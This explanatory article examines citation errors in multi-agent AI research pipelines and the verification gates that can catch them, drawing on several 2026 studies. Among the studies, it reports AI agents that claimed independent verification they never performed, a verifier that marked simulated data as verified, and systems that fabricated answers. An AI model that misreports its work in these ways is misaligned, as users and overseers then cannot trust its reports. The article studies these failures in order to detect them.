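# Checking facts and citations at each stage of multi-agent research pipelines

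## How research pipelines write reports and what can be wrong with a citation

In a research pipeline, several language-model agents divide the work of writing a long report with citations. An agent is a program that lets a language model call tools and act on the results. One agent plans, others search and take notes, and another writes. Companies sell such systems under names like "deep research", and readers rely on the citations to decide what to believe. Some pipelines also contain a verifier, which checks the output of one step before the next step uses it. The practical question is how many errors these intermediate checks catch that a review of the finished report would miss.

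In June 2026 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI after outsiders found most of its citations faulty. KPMG had published the report, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, in October 2025, with 45 citations supporting case studies on how companies around the world use AI agents. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, checked all 45. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* counts five citations that accurately identify a real source, 28 that attach a paraphrased title or some other false detail to a real source, and 12 that are too vague or flawed to tell whether a source exists.

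GPTZero then took the 33 citations it could match to a source and checked whether the source supported the claim. Twelve did, seven did in part and fourteen did not. Whether a citation was accurate was fairly independent of whether its source supported the claim. Of the five accurate citations, only one led to a source that fully supported the claim. Six of the sixteen that GPTZero classed as hallucinated led to a source that did support it, once someone had worked out which page the citation referred to. In one case study, KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using AI agents for real-time analytics. The nearest match for the citation is a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit investing in a Swedish startup, and it does not mention AI agents.

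GPTZero has a product to sell, so outside confirmation matters. According to International Accounting Bulletin, the *Financial Times* verified the passages GPTZero had flagged; the bank UBS called KPMG's account of its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called the account of its own agents "not accurate". KPMG told City AM (*KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*) that it had removed the report and was reviewing how it came to publish it. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool was used to write the report, because the errors are of a kind that language models make and people rarely do, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The case is good evidence about what faulty citations look like, but it provides no evidence about any particular pipeline.

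### From question to report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the research process to a question *q*, an evidence pool *D* and a report *r*. The agent calls a search tool, which returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch tool, which returns the text of a page. The pages accumulate in *D*. When the agent stops searching, the model writes the report from the question and the pool, *r = f(q, D)*.

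A multi-agent pipeline splits this work into stages, each passing its output to the next. In the planning stage, an agent breaks the question into smaller ones that a search engine can handle, and often drafts an outline. In the research stage, agents run the searches, read pages and write research notes, which are the findings, quotations and references that the writer will work from. The drafting stage turns the notes into prose with citations. The order is not strict. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which an orchestrator (the agent that assigns tasks to the others) reviews the collected material after each round of reading and either issues new tasks or calls the writer. It also calls the writer when the computing budget runs out, even if the evidence is incomplete.

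*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, which in May 2026 were the top two open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks. In both systems, a searcher compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher writes cited notes from these, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. AI-Q has a separate planner. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator writes the plan before any search, and another agent, the reporter, writes one chapter at a time.

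Each agent receives little of what the others have done. The researcher works from the searcher's summaries and snippets, and the orchestrator works from what the researcher writes based on them. An agent writing the final report may therefore cite a page whose content has been condensed twice before reaching it. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citation can go wrong at every handover. The agents nearest to the sources also tend to run on the cheapest models. MS-Agent, for example, uses GPT-5 nano for the searcher, GPT-5 mini for the reporter and the full GPT-5 only for the orchestrator.

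Some designers deliberately limit what each agent receives. In the writing pipeline of *VeriTrace* (2026), planning relies on an index of the available evidence that leaves out the verbatim quotations. The section writer gets the evidence for its own section and the end of the text so far (15,000 characters by default). The software strips the citation markers from that text, so the writer cannot take a reference from an earlier section and attach it to something new. If the writer invents a marker anyway, a filter removes it. The drawback is that an agent that never receives a page cannot detect that an earlier agent misread it. Only the trace, the full record of a run with its plans, searches, pages read and messages between agents, contains everything, and readers of the finished report almost never get it.

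### What a citation can get wrong

The unit for checking is the claim, a statement that can be checked on its own. A sentence often contains several claims. In its sentence about UBS, KPMG said that AI agents were used in investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring, and a source might support one of these claims but not mention the others.

A claim has factual grounding if material that the pipeline retrieved supports it. Citation fidelity is stricter, requiring that the cited source exists, that the pipeline read it, and that it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim as separate questions, much as GPTZero did with its two passes over the KPMG report. A model can also cite a real and relevant page that the pipeline never read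 and that the model knows only from a search snippet or its training data, and readers can't tell this from the finished text.

A claim is fabricated if nothing the pipeline retrieved supports it, and misattributed if its cited source does not support it, even if another retrieved source does. A fabricated claim with a citation is therefore also misattributed. If a retrieved source supports a misattributed claim, the claim needs only a new citation, whereas a fabricated claim needs new research or deletion. Telling the two apart requires the trace. GPTZero could tell that a press release about a Swedish startup did not support a claim about Verbund's AI agents, but not whether KPMG had read another page that did and failed to cite it.

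A grounded claim can still be false, because the retrieved pages that support it may be wrong. A model may also recall a correct fact from its training that no retrieved page contains, which counts as fabrication under the definition above. That term is harsh for a correct fact, but a reader who follows the citation to verify it will not find it there.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a pipeline receives a question about how well a drug prevents strokes. Its research stage retrieves a source showing that the drug cut strokes from 5.0% to 4.0% among 1,200 patients over 65. The finished report cites that source for the sentence "the drug cuts strokes by 20%."

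The arithmetic is right, since a fall from 5.0 to 4.0 is a fall of one fifth. The source exists, the link works, the pipeline read the page, and the page is about the right drug. But the sentence leaves out the age limit, so it covers patients of 50, about whom the trial provides no information. One agent could have dropped the limit when writing the research notes, or another when turning the notes into prose, and the sentence would read the same either way.

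This error is hard to classify. It is a misattribution because the cited source does not support the claim as worded. Unless another retrieved page covers younger patients, it also meets the literal definition of a fabrication, though nothing in it is made up. Hirsch and colleagues label a sentence a hallucination if the input supports it only in part, while GPTZero gave partial support its own category. Among the 33 KPMG citations that GPTZero could judge, counting partial support as a pass raises the pass rate from 36% to 58%.

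Suppose an editor restores the limit, so the sentence reads "among patients over 65, the drug cuts strokes by 20%". The source now supports the sentence, but it may still be false. If half of the 1,200 patients took the drug, there were 30 strokes without it and 24 with it, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance. A larger trial might find no benefit. A verifier that compares the sentence with its source should still pass it, because finding out whether the drug works is a separate task.

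A verifier is the agent or program that checks another agent's output. It may be fixed code that matches an address, a quotation or a number, or a language model that judges meaning. A gate is a check that work must pass before it moves to the next stage. One gate might compare the research notes with the source page, and another the draft with the notes. An end review looks only at the finished report. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) describes PTAH, a system with a verifier in the planning, research and writing stages. Different arrangements can catch different errors. If the notes already lack the age limit, a gate that compares the draft with the notes will let the stroke sentence through. An end review that opens the cited page may catch it, but one that checks only that the link works and the topic fits will not.

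### How often citations fail

Citation accuracy is the share of a report's citations whose source supports the claim attached to it. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues measured it on public products, without access to their plans or notes. They asked each system 303 questions: 168 debate questions from the website ProCon and 135 questions from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. Browser scripts collected each answer, its citations and their URLs. A language model, GPT-5 by default, split the answer into statements, and another tool downloaded the full text of the sources.

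Two grids hold the result for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation matrix *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support matrix *S*, a cell is 1 if a language-model judge finds that the source supports the statement, cited or not. Citation accuracy is the overlap between the two grids divided by the number of citations:

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

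The illustration in *DeepTRACE* has seven statements, five sources and seven citations. Four of the citations point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The metric counts the other three equally as errors, although they fail in different ways. Two are attached to a statement that none of the five sources supports, which is about as close as one can come to showing fabrication without the trace. The third is a misattribution, because a different source on the list supports the statement.

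As of 27 August 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems, in the summary figure that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give. Their detailed results for deep research products, and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, are these:

| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
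| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Four simpler search engines scored between 39.8% (GPT-4.5) and 68.3% (You.com). The summary range starts a little too high, since GPT-5 web search scored well below 40%. For Gemini, the text gives 40.3% but the table gives 50.3%, so one of them is presumably an error.

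Citation accuracy covers only the statements that carry a citation, as the right-hand column shows. Perplexity's deep research mode attached about one citation for every five statements. Most of those citations were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support in any source it listed. These two results are hard to reconcile, because the accurate citations would have to be mostly on sentences that the judge had classed as filler, so individual cells of the table deserve some caution.

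The judge is another reason to distrust small differences in score. Two people did 100 of the support checks by hand, and their labels correlated with the judge's at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. The full study needed some 80,000 such judgments. The calculation also excluded the sources whose addresses returned an error or were behind a paywall, about 15% of the total, so a dead link did not count against a system. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. It seems safe to conclude that the systems differ widely and that most of them cite badly, but a four-point gap between two products is weak evidence of a real difference.

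Those products are now more than a year old. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 later models, since superseded, on 130 research questions. The models included GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and three open models. Among the commercial models, the share of citations whose source supported the stated facts ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, even though nearly all the links worked. The share for GPT-5.4 was 47.7%.

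The methods behind this range and the one from *DeepTRACE* differ too much to show whether anything improved in the nine months between them. Onweller and colleagues fail a claim when the judge is uncertain, and they check a citation at the end of a passage against every uncited sentence before it, including some that the writer may not have meant it to cover. The search budget matters at least as much as the model. GPT-5.4 scored 79% with two tool calls and 17% with 150, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58% over the same range.

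*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* quotes citation accuracies on DeepResearch Bench of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, but a best citation-quality score of only 65% on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity. The full range of results, from 17% to 94%, reflects differences in questions, search budgets and rules for partial support as much as differences between systems, so there is no single failure rate. All of these tests grade finished text, so they would count the sentence about the stroke drug as one failed citation without identifying which agent had dropped the age limit.

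## Where errors enter a run and how they spread

Only the trace can show which agent dropped the age limit from the sentence about the stroke drug. Suppose it was the research agent, whose note reads "the drug cuts strokes by 20% in adults". The orchestrator reads the note and sends another agent to look up the right dose for patients in their forties. That agent finds an accurate page on dosing for a different use of the drug and adds a second note. The writer receives two notes that seem consistent and writes a section on treating younger patients. Every step after the first was reasonable given its input, and every link in the section works.

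Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a real run that failed in much the same way. The question asked for the total points in a snooker match, which the agent had to identify from its pattern of high breaks, the year the loser turned professional and the date the referee gained international status. The agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking it against these conditions. It then looked up frame scores for the final and ran several searches on the referee. For the loser, it used the year Zhao Xintong turned professional, although Zhao had won. It never went back to look for another match. Most of the language models tested on finding the errors in this run identified the mix-up of winner and loser but missed the premature choice that had led to it.

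An error can also appear better supported as it passes between agents. In another run from the same study, the main agent asked a worker to find a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The worker reported a match, though the trace contains no searches by the worker. The main agent accepted the match and added that it had confirmed the historian's education and the acknowledgments in an essay. The final answer described all of this as independently verified. The answer happened to be right, so a reviewer checking it against the answer key would have found nothing wrong.

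Both runs come from a collection of 2,790, produced by running two agent frameworks with three language models on 465 short-answer questions. Wang, Feng and colleagues divided each run into spans, each with a single local goal, such as one search or one comparison. They used language models to flag spans with possible errors, and human experts confirmed or corrected the labels. At least one error appeared in 97.3% of failed runs, but also in 36.9% of successful ones.

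The error rate was 2.9% for retrieval spans, 60.5% for decisions such as choosing between candidates, and 51.8% for final answers. Part of the difference comes from the labelling rules. A failed search or a tentative guess does not count as an error, but a span that repeats an earlier mistake counts as another error. The rates therefore show where agents commit to errors, which may be well after the errors first appeared.

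Where errors begin also depends on the question. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigns each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, about 78% of failures came from a bad choice of search direction. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for AI assistants, the share was about 6%, and more of the failures came when the agent combined its findings. Checking the first searches could therefore catch far more errors on BrowseComp than on GAIA.

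### How DeepHalluBench takes a run apart

The DeepHalluBench benchmark covers both short answers and reports, which are harder to grade. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) treat a run as a loop of planning, searching and summarizing, with the finished report as the last summary, and distinguish four types of hallucination.

A grounding hallucination is a claim that its sources do not support, because it is either fabricated or misattributed. In a noise-induced hallucination, the system retrieves relevant evidence but does not use it. This stretches the usual meaning of "hallucination", since the failure need not produce a false claim. Intent hallucinations occur during planning, when the system takes an action that departs from the question or silently ignores a restriction, such as "full-time" in a request for job openings. Propagation occurs when a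 later action builds on hallucinated content, as the search for a dose does in the invented example.

Commercial products rarely release structured logs, so Zhan and colleagues wrote parsers for the web pages on which the products display their progress. These parsers capture only the part of the trace that the provider chooses to show. A language model then splits this material into units small enough to check. It turns the question into a list of restrictions, each plan into a list of actions, and each summary into a list of claims with their citations. For example, a sentence about a job opening in Menlo Park and Seattle becomes two claims. The action "Search for issues within the target module that have the specified label" stays whole, because splitting it would separate the search from its conditions. The researchers also instruct the model to discard statements with words like "may"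 or "likely", so guesses that the research system marks as guesses aren't counted.

To check a claim in the report, a cascade of a small classifier and a larger language model compares it with the documents it cites. If they do not support it, the comparison widens to everything the system retrieved, to tell misattribution from fabrication. Here no claim counts as both. Claims from intermediate summaries face the whole retrieval history from the start, and they can also pass if they follow from earlier claims that passed. The grounding rate is the share of claims *C* that fail:

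$$H_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabrication}}| + |C_{\text{misattribution}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}$$

For each action, a language model receives the question, the earlier actions and the most relevant earlier findings. It judges whether the action departs from the question or rests on a hallucinated claim. The propagation rate is the share of actions *A* that rest on a hallucinated claim:

$$H_P = \frac{|A_{\text{propagation}}|}{|A_{\text{total}}|}$$

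The intent rate adds the share of actions that depart from the question to the share of restrictions that no action addressed. For the noise score, software groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance. Each ignored group adds a penalty equal to its size multiplied by the number of lower-ranked groups the system used, divided by the ignored group's rank. The score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

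Two annotators checked the method by hand on 20 runs with about 8,800 units. Their independent judgments agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhan and colleagues used the results to revise the prompts over three rounds, and the share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% to about 4%. They apparently revised and tested the prompts on the same 20 runs, so the 4% is a best case.

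### Six systems on 100 hard questions

The questions are hard by design. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source research agents on 322 candidates from three existing collections and kept, from each collection, the 25 questions that produced the most hallucinations. They made another 25 by altering answerable questions until no answer existed. Half of the 100 call for a report and half for a short answer. They then tested five commercial products and one open-source system, Salesforce's:

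| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Actions that depart from the question | Restrictions ignored | Actions resting on an earlier hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
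| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Grok does not display its plans, so its row is incomplete. Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen all have a grounding rate of 22% or 23%, and they differ mainly in how that rate divides between fabrication and misattribution. OpenAI's system fabricates more than the other three but attaches fewer claims to the wrong source. Rates on ordinary questions would presumably be lower. But the judge's instructions favor "supported" in doubtful cases, which lowers the grounding rates.

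The Salesforce system has the best noise score but ignores the most restrictions. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it scores well on noise because it retrieves less and so has less to overlook. A verifier that checked only whether the system had used its evidence would rate it highly, without detecting that it had ignored more than a quarter of what the user asked for.

The way these systems use evidence also affects which errors survive. They drew on fewer passages later in a run, and the noise score tended to rise even when the retrieved documents became more relevant. They also favored repetition, as among the most relevant quarter of topic groups in each run, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. A correction that appears on only one page, late in the search, therefore has a poor chance of reaching the notes.

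### Questions that have no answer

Zhan and colleagues made questions unanswerable by changing one detail in each. In one question, for example, they changed a footballer's zodiac sign from Taurus to Scorpio, so that no player fitted. They spent about 30 minutes on each altered question to confirm that it had no answer. The correct response is to report that no answer exists. Each system had two attempts at every short-answer question, and one correct attempt was enough.

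| System | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions correctly refused | Refusals among all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 60% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Salesforce looks best on the unanswerable questions, but it refused 40 of the 50 questions overall. If 20 of those refusals were on unanswerable questions, the other 20 were on answerable ones, so it refused both kinds equally often. By the same arithmetic, Perplexity refused 13 answerable questions and eight unanswerable ones, while OpenAI refused four answerable questions and seven unanswerable ones. Zhan and colleagues credit OpenAI and Perplexity with telling the two kinds apart, but these counts support that only weakly for OpenAI and not at all for Perplexity. The splits are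 approximate because the refusal column may count the two attempts differently.

Gemini never identified a question as impossible, which makes it the worrying case for a research pipeline. A planner that accepts a false premise will search for something that does not exist, and the writer will have to fill a section with whatever the searches return.

### What early errors imply for early checks

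Zhan and colleagues also divided each run into thirds and linked errors that appeared to depend on one another. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that triggered others occurred in the first third, which they take as a reason to correct errors early. But in the systems that display their plans, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucination.

Both can be true because they measure different things. The 57% is a share of the errors that triggered others, so it doesn't show how many such errors there were. The links used to calculate it also include false claims that lead to other false claims, whereas the propagation rate counts only actions. An early mistake could pass from one summary to the next and into the report without changing a search.

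The 57% is also close to what chance would produce. An error that triggers another must come before it, so it will tend to fall early in any system. If two errors fall at random points in a run, the earlier one lies in the first third 56% of the time. The links between errors are also uncertain, because they rest mostly on a classifier's judgment that one false claim implies another, and two such claims could both stem from the same misread page.

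The propagation rate may be an underestimate. By Zhan and colleagues' description, the judge receives earlier findings from a store of claims that passed verification, so it is unclear how it could detect that an action rests on a claim that failed. Even a low rate adds up over the roughly 155 actions in each run of the human audit. At that length, the rates imply between one misdirected action in every three runs (Perplexity) and almost three per run (Qwen). A single misdirected action may do harm, as in the snooker run.

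The evidence for early checks is weaker than the 57% suggests. If early errors mostly spread as claims, a check just before drafting could stop many of them, provided it compares the notes with the original pages. Checking after every search would add little for those errors. It would help more with errors that redirect the research, which seem to be rare but waste a lot of work. Ignored restrictions are a stronger reason to check early because they are much more common, and if one is found only in the final review, the pipeline has to go back and do the missing research.

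Some systems make many of their errors late in a run. More than 40% of the Salesforce system's errors fell in the last third. A stronger model made little difference to that share, which went from 43.4% to 42.7% when Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 20 questions.

### Contrary evidence that nobody used

A check between stages is more useful if the information needed to catch the error is already available. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such information in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the runs (88) come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that mostly require web research. In 29 of those, an orchestrator directed a web-browsing agent and other specialists, and in the other 59, a manager assembled a group of agents in expert roles.

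The original error recorded for each run was the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the Who&When runs, the median position of this error was 18% of the way through, and the median gap between it and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Many of these runs are short, with about nine steps in the typical expert-group run, so 18% can mean the second step. In a fifth of the expert-group runs, the error entered before any research began, because the manager handed over a garbled or different task. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, and 26% were fabrications.

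In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had this evidence in its input and did not act on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these 19, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in seven other runs, but those runs still failed.

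These figures come only from failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and recovered would have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so the 88% is not the general rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence. That evidence was present when the error entered in only 32 of the 68 runs. In the rest it appeared later, so a gate that checked the faulty step only once, when the step occurred, would have had no contrary evidence to use.

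An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the orchestrator's new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, and the same loop came back in a different form. Wang, Wen and colleagues judge that going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, which the agents would have followed again. A gate that rejects a note and simply asks for another could fail in the same way.

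Claude, a language model, annotated all the traces, with a separate instance reading each one in full. It followed a written protocol and had to tie every event to a specific step, and software checked the records for missing or invalid entries. The Who&When collection also has human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, which Claude did not see. The step it marked as the error's origin matched the human label exactly in 45% of runs and was within one step of it in 59%. The origin was earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11, and Wang, Wen and colleagues reviewed those 11 by hand. An earlier origin does not necessarily contradict the human label, because the decisive mistake may have followed from an assumption already in the plan. No human annotated the same traces under the same protocol, so the accuracy of the other fields, including contrary evidence, is unknown.

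An independent study by Wang, Feng and colleagues gives reason for caution. They tested how well language models find the first error in a trace, using 1,000 runs with expert-reviewed labels, and the best combination of model and method was right in 24% of them. Their spans and instructions differ from those in the Claude protocol, so the 24% does not carry over directly. Still, the finding that most failures began early and had unused evidence against them seems more secure than the figure of 0.18. Only experiments, such as planting known errors, can show whether a check at that point would have prevented the failure.

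### Errors that begin in the draft

If the note was accurate and the writer dropped the age limit while drafting, every earlier gate was right to pass the material, because the false claim did not exist yet. The same is true when the writer merges findings about two groups of patients or puts a citation after the wrong clause. A comparison such as "the most effective of the three drugs" may appear in none of the notes and arise only when the writer combines three of them.

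Drafting also creates errors when the outline calls for more than the notes contain. The writer may fill the gap with what the model remembers or makes up, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* calls synthesis hallucination. The paper tested two open-source systems on 100 report-writing tasks, with GPT-5 as judge. The judge found synthesis hallucination in 25 runs of Open Deep Research and 80 runs of Step Deep Research. In 60 of those 80, it found no other problem, such as neglecting contradictory sources or drifting from the question. Open Deep Research ran on GPT-5 and Step Deep Research on a different model, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of judge. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) also classifies failures in research agents. Fabricated content accounts for 19% of the failures it counts, the largest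 share of any type at the writing stage.

In some DeepHalluBench runs on short-answer questions, Zhan and colleagues found no hallucinations in the research, but the search had failed to find the evidence needed to answer. The Salesforce system then tended to report that it had no answer, while the commercial products often made one up. A check before drafting could have flagged the missing evidence, but only a check on the answer itself could have caught that it was made up.

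## Checks made by fixed rules

A pipeline can place a check at any point where these errors enter. The cheapest kind is a rule-based check, in which fixed code compares one piece of text or data with another. *PaperClaw* (2026), a system that writes research papers, has a format reviewer of this kind with no language model in it, so an agent cannot talk the reviewer out of reporting an error. Six rules cover most of what such code can do in a research pipeline:

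| Rule | What goes in | What the code compares it with | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | A plan, research notes or a draft | A fixed template | A list of violations |
| Working link | A cited address | The web server's response | Opens, fails or unclear |
| Opened page | The cited addresses | The addresses of the pages opened in the trace | Citations of pages the run never opened |
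| Bibliographic record | Title, authors and year | Entries in scholarly databases | Match, mismatch or not found |
| Quotation | A quoted passage | The text of the cited page | Found or not found |
| Number | A figure in the text | A value in the source, within a tolerance | Match or no match |

The sentence "the drug cuts strokes by 20%" passes most of these rules even though it no longer says that the result applies only to patients over 65. Its citation has the right format, the link works, the run opened the page, the trial has a bibliographic record, and there is no quotation to check. Only the number rule flags the sentence, but it flags the 20%, which is correct, and not the missing age limit.

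### Output format

Format rules stop malformed output from reaching the next stage. In *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*, for example, code checks whether the planner's output and tool calls have the required structure. Citations need a fixed format too, because the other rules cannot run on a citation that the code cannot find. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, requires the writer to enclose the exact words that a source supports in tags with the page's identifier. Tags are invalid if they follow the claim instead of enclosing it, or if the identifier is invented.

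Wrapping the words also marks which claim a citation covers, which ordinary reports don't do. Onweller and colleagues wrote a parser that recognizes five citation notations, including numbered references, footnotes and inline links. It uses no language model, so its results are reproducible, but the number of preceding sentences it assigns to each citation is still a guess.

Some models fail even this check. In the same study, the commercial models produced validly cited reports for 83% to 100% of questions, while the three open models did so for 40%, 30% and 17%. A format rule doesn't check content, so it would also accept the stroke sentence if 20% were changed to 50%.

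### Whether the link opens

Code tests a link by sending a request to the address and checking the status code returned, such as 200 for a normal page or 404 for a missing one. A 404 does not show whether the page once existed or the writer invented the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch looked up the failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of saved web pages. They counted an address as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none.

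Across ten systems tested on DeepResearch Bench, the study found that 3% to 13% of each system's links were invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest rate (3.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research the highest (13.3%). Gemini also produced nearly half of the 23,269 links in this dataset. The second dataset has 168,021 links, from three models answering questions written by experts. For these, the study reports only the share that did not open, which ranged from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

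Results for OpenAI's Deep Research show why the archive lookup is useful. About 10% of its links were dead, but roughly two thirds of those pages had once existed. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any dead link. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the method can also overcount invented links, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented once it goes offline.

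A failed request is weak evidence against a citation. Onweller and colleagues trace link failures to pages that had moved or disappeared, timeouts, paywalls, and bot detection. Servers that block automated requests usually return the code 403. When Rao and colleagues retried 383 such addresses in an automated browser, 99.7% led to a live page or to a working site that blocked access. They therefore left 403 responses out of their failure counts, whereas Onweller and colleagues count them as failures. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes a citation that would have received the top score for its source if the government website had not shut down. The check can also pass a bad link, because some sites return a normal page, with code 200, for any address.

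Dead links are easy to repair. Rao and colleagues packaged their test as an 83-line program and let three models call it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The status of between 10% and 20% of links remained unclear. The smaller GPT-5 nano called the program but kept proposing addresses that it had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so a model could have replaced a dead link to the right page with a working link to the wrong one and still been counted as successful. The final gate in *MIRA* (2026), an agent that writes illustrated reports, has the same limit because it checks only that there are enough references and that they are reachable.

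### Whether the run opened the page

A stricter rule accepts a citation only if the trace shows that the run opened the page. This excludes invented addresses without needing an archive, and also excludes real pages that the model knows only from its training data. Rao and colleagues suspect that such a restriction explains why OpenAI's Deep Research invented only 3.5% of its links, but they could not inspect the product to confirm it.

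*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* requires the cited address to be identical to one the run accessed. Exact matching produces false alarms when a page has two addresses, such as one with a tracking code and one without, so the program may need to convert both to a standard form first. Designers also have to decide what counts as retrieved. *Dr.Credit* does not allow citations of pages that appeared only in search results, whereas *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another training method, allows the writer to cite search snippets.

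That choice can determine whether most of a report's citations pass. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. The strict rule would reject its citations to the other 81%, even when the search snippet fully supports the claim.

An agent may also open a page without receiving the passage that matters, because a visit in *Dr.Credit* returns at most 2,048 tokens per page (a token is a word or part of one). Once the run has opened the page on the stroke trial, the rule will accept that citation after any sentence. Unlike a link test, this rule requires the trace, so a reviewer who has only the finished report cannot apply it.

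### Whether the reference matches a record

Code can check an academic reference's title, authors and year against databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking manuscripts, labels each reference as validated, suspicious or impossible to validate. The last label is for sources such as unpublished manuscripts. After downloading a paper, the tool compares the title on the first page with the reference so that later checks do not run on the wrong document.

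In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, incorrect identifiers and works they could not trace.

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
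| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged real references about as often as problematic ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this sample. It is designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of conferences, which may be part of the reason. RefChecker uses a language model to recheck suspicious cases, so it is not purely rule-based. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems come from a single document, but the false alarm rates are too high for a gate that rejects work automatically. At these rates, if five of a report's 100 references were bad, CheckIfExist would flag all five, along with about 45 good ones.

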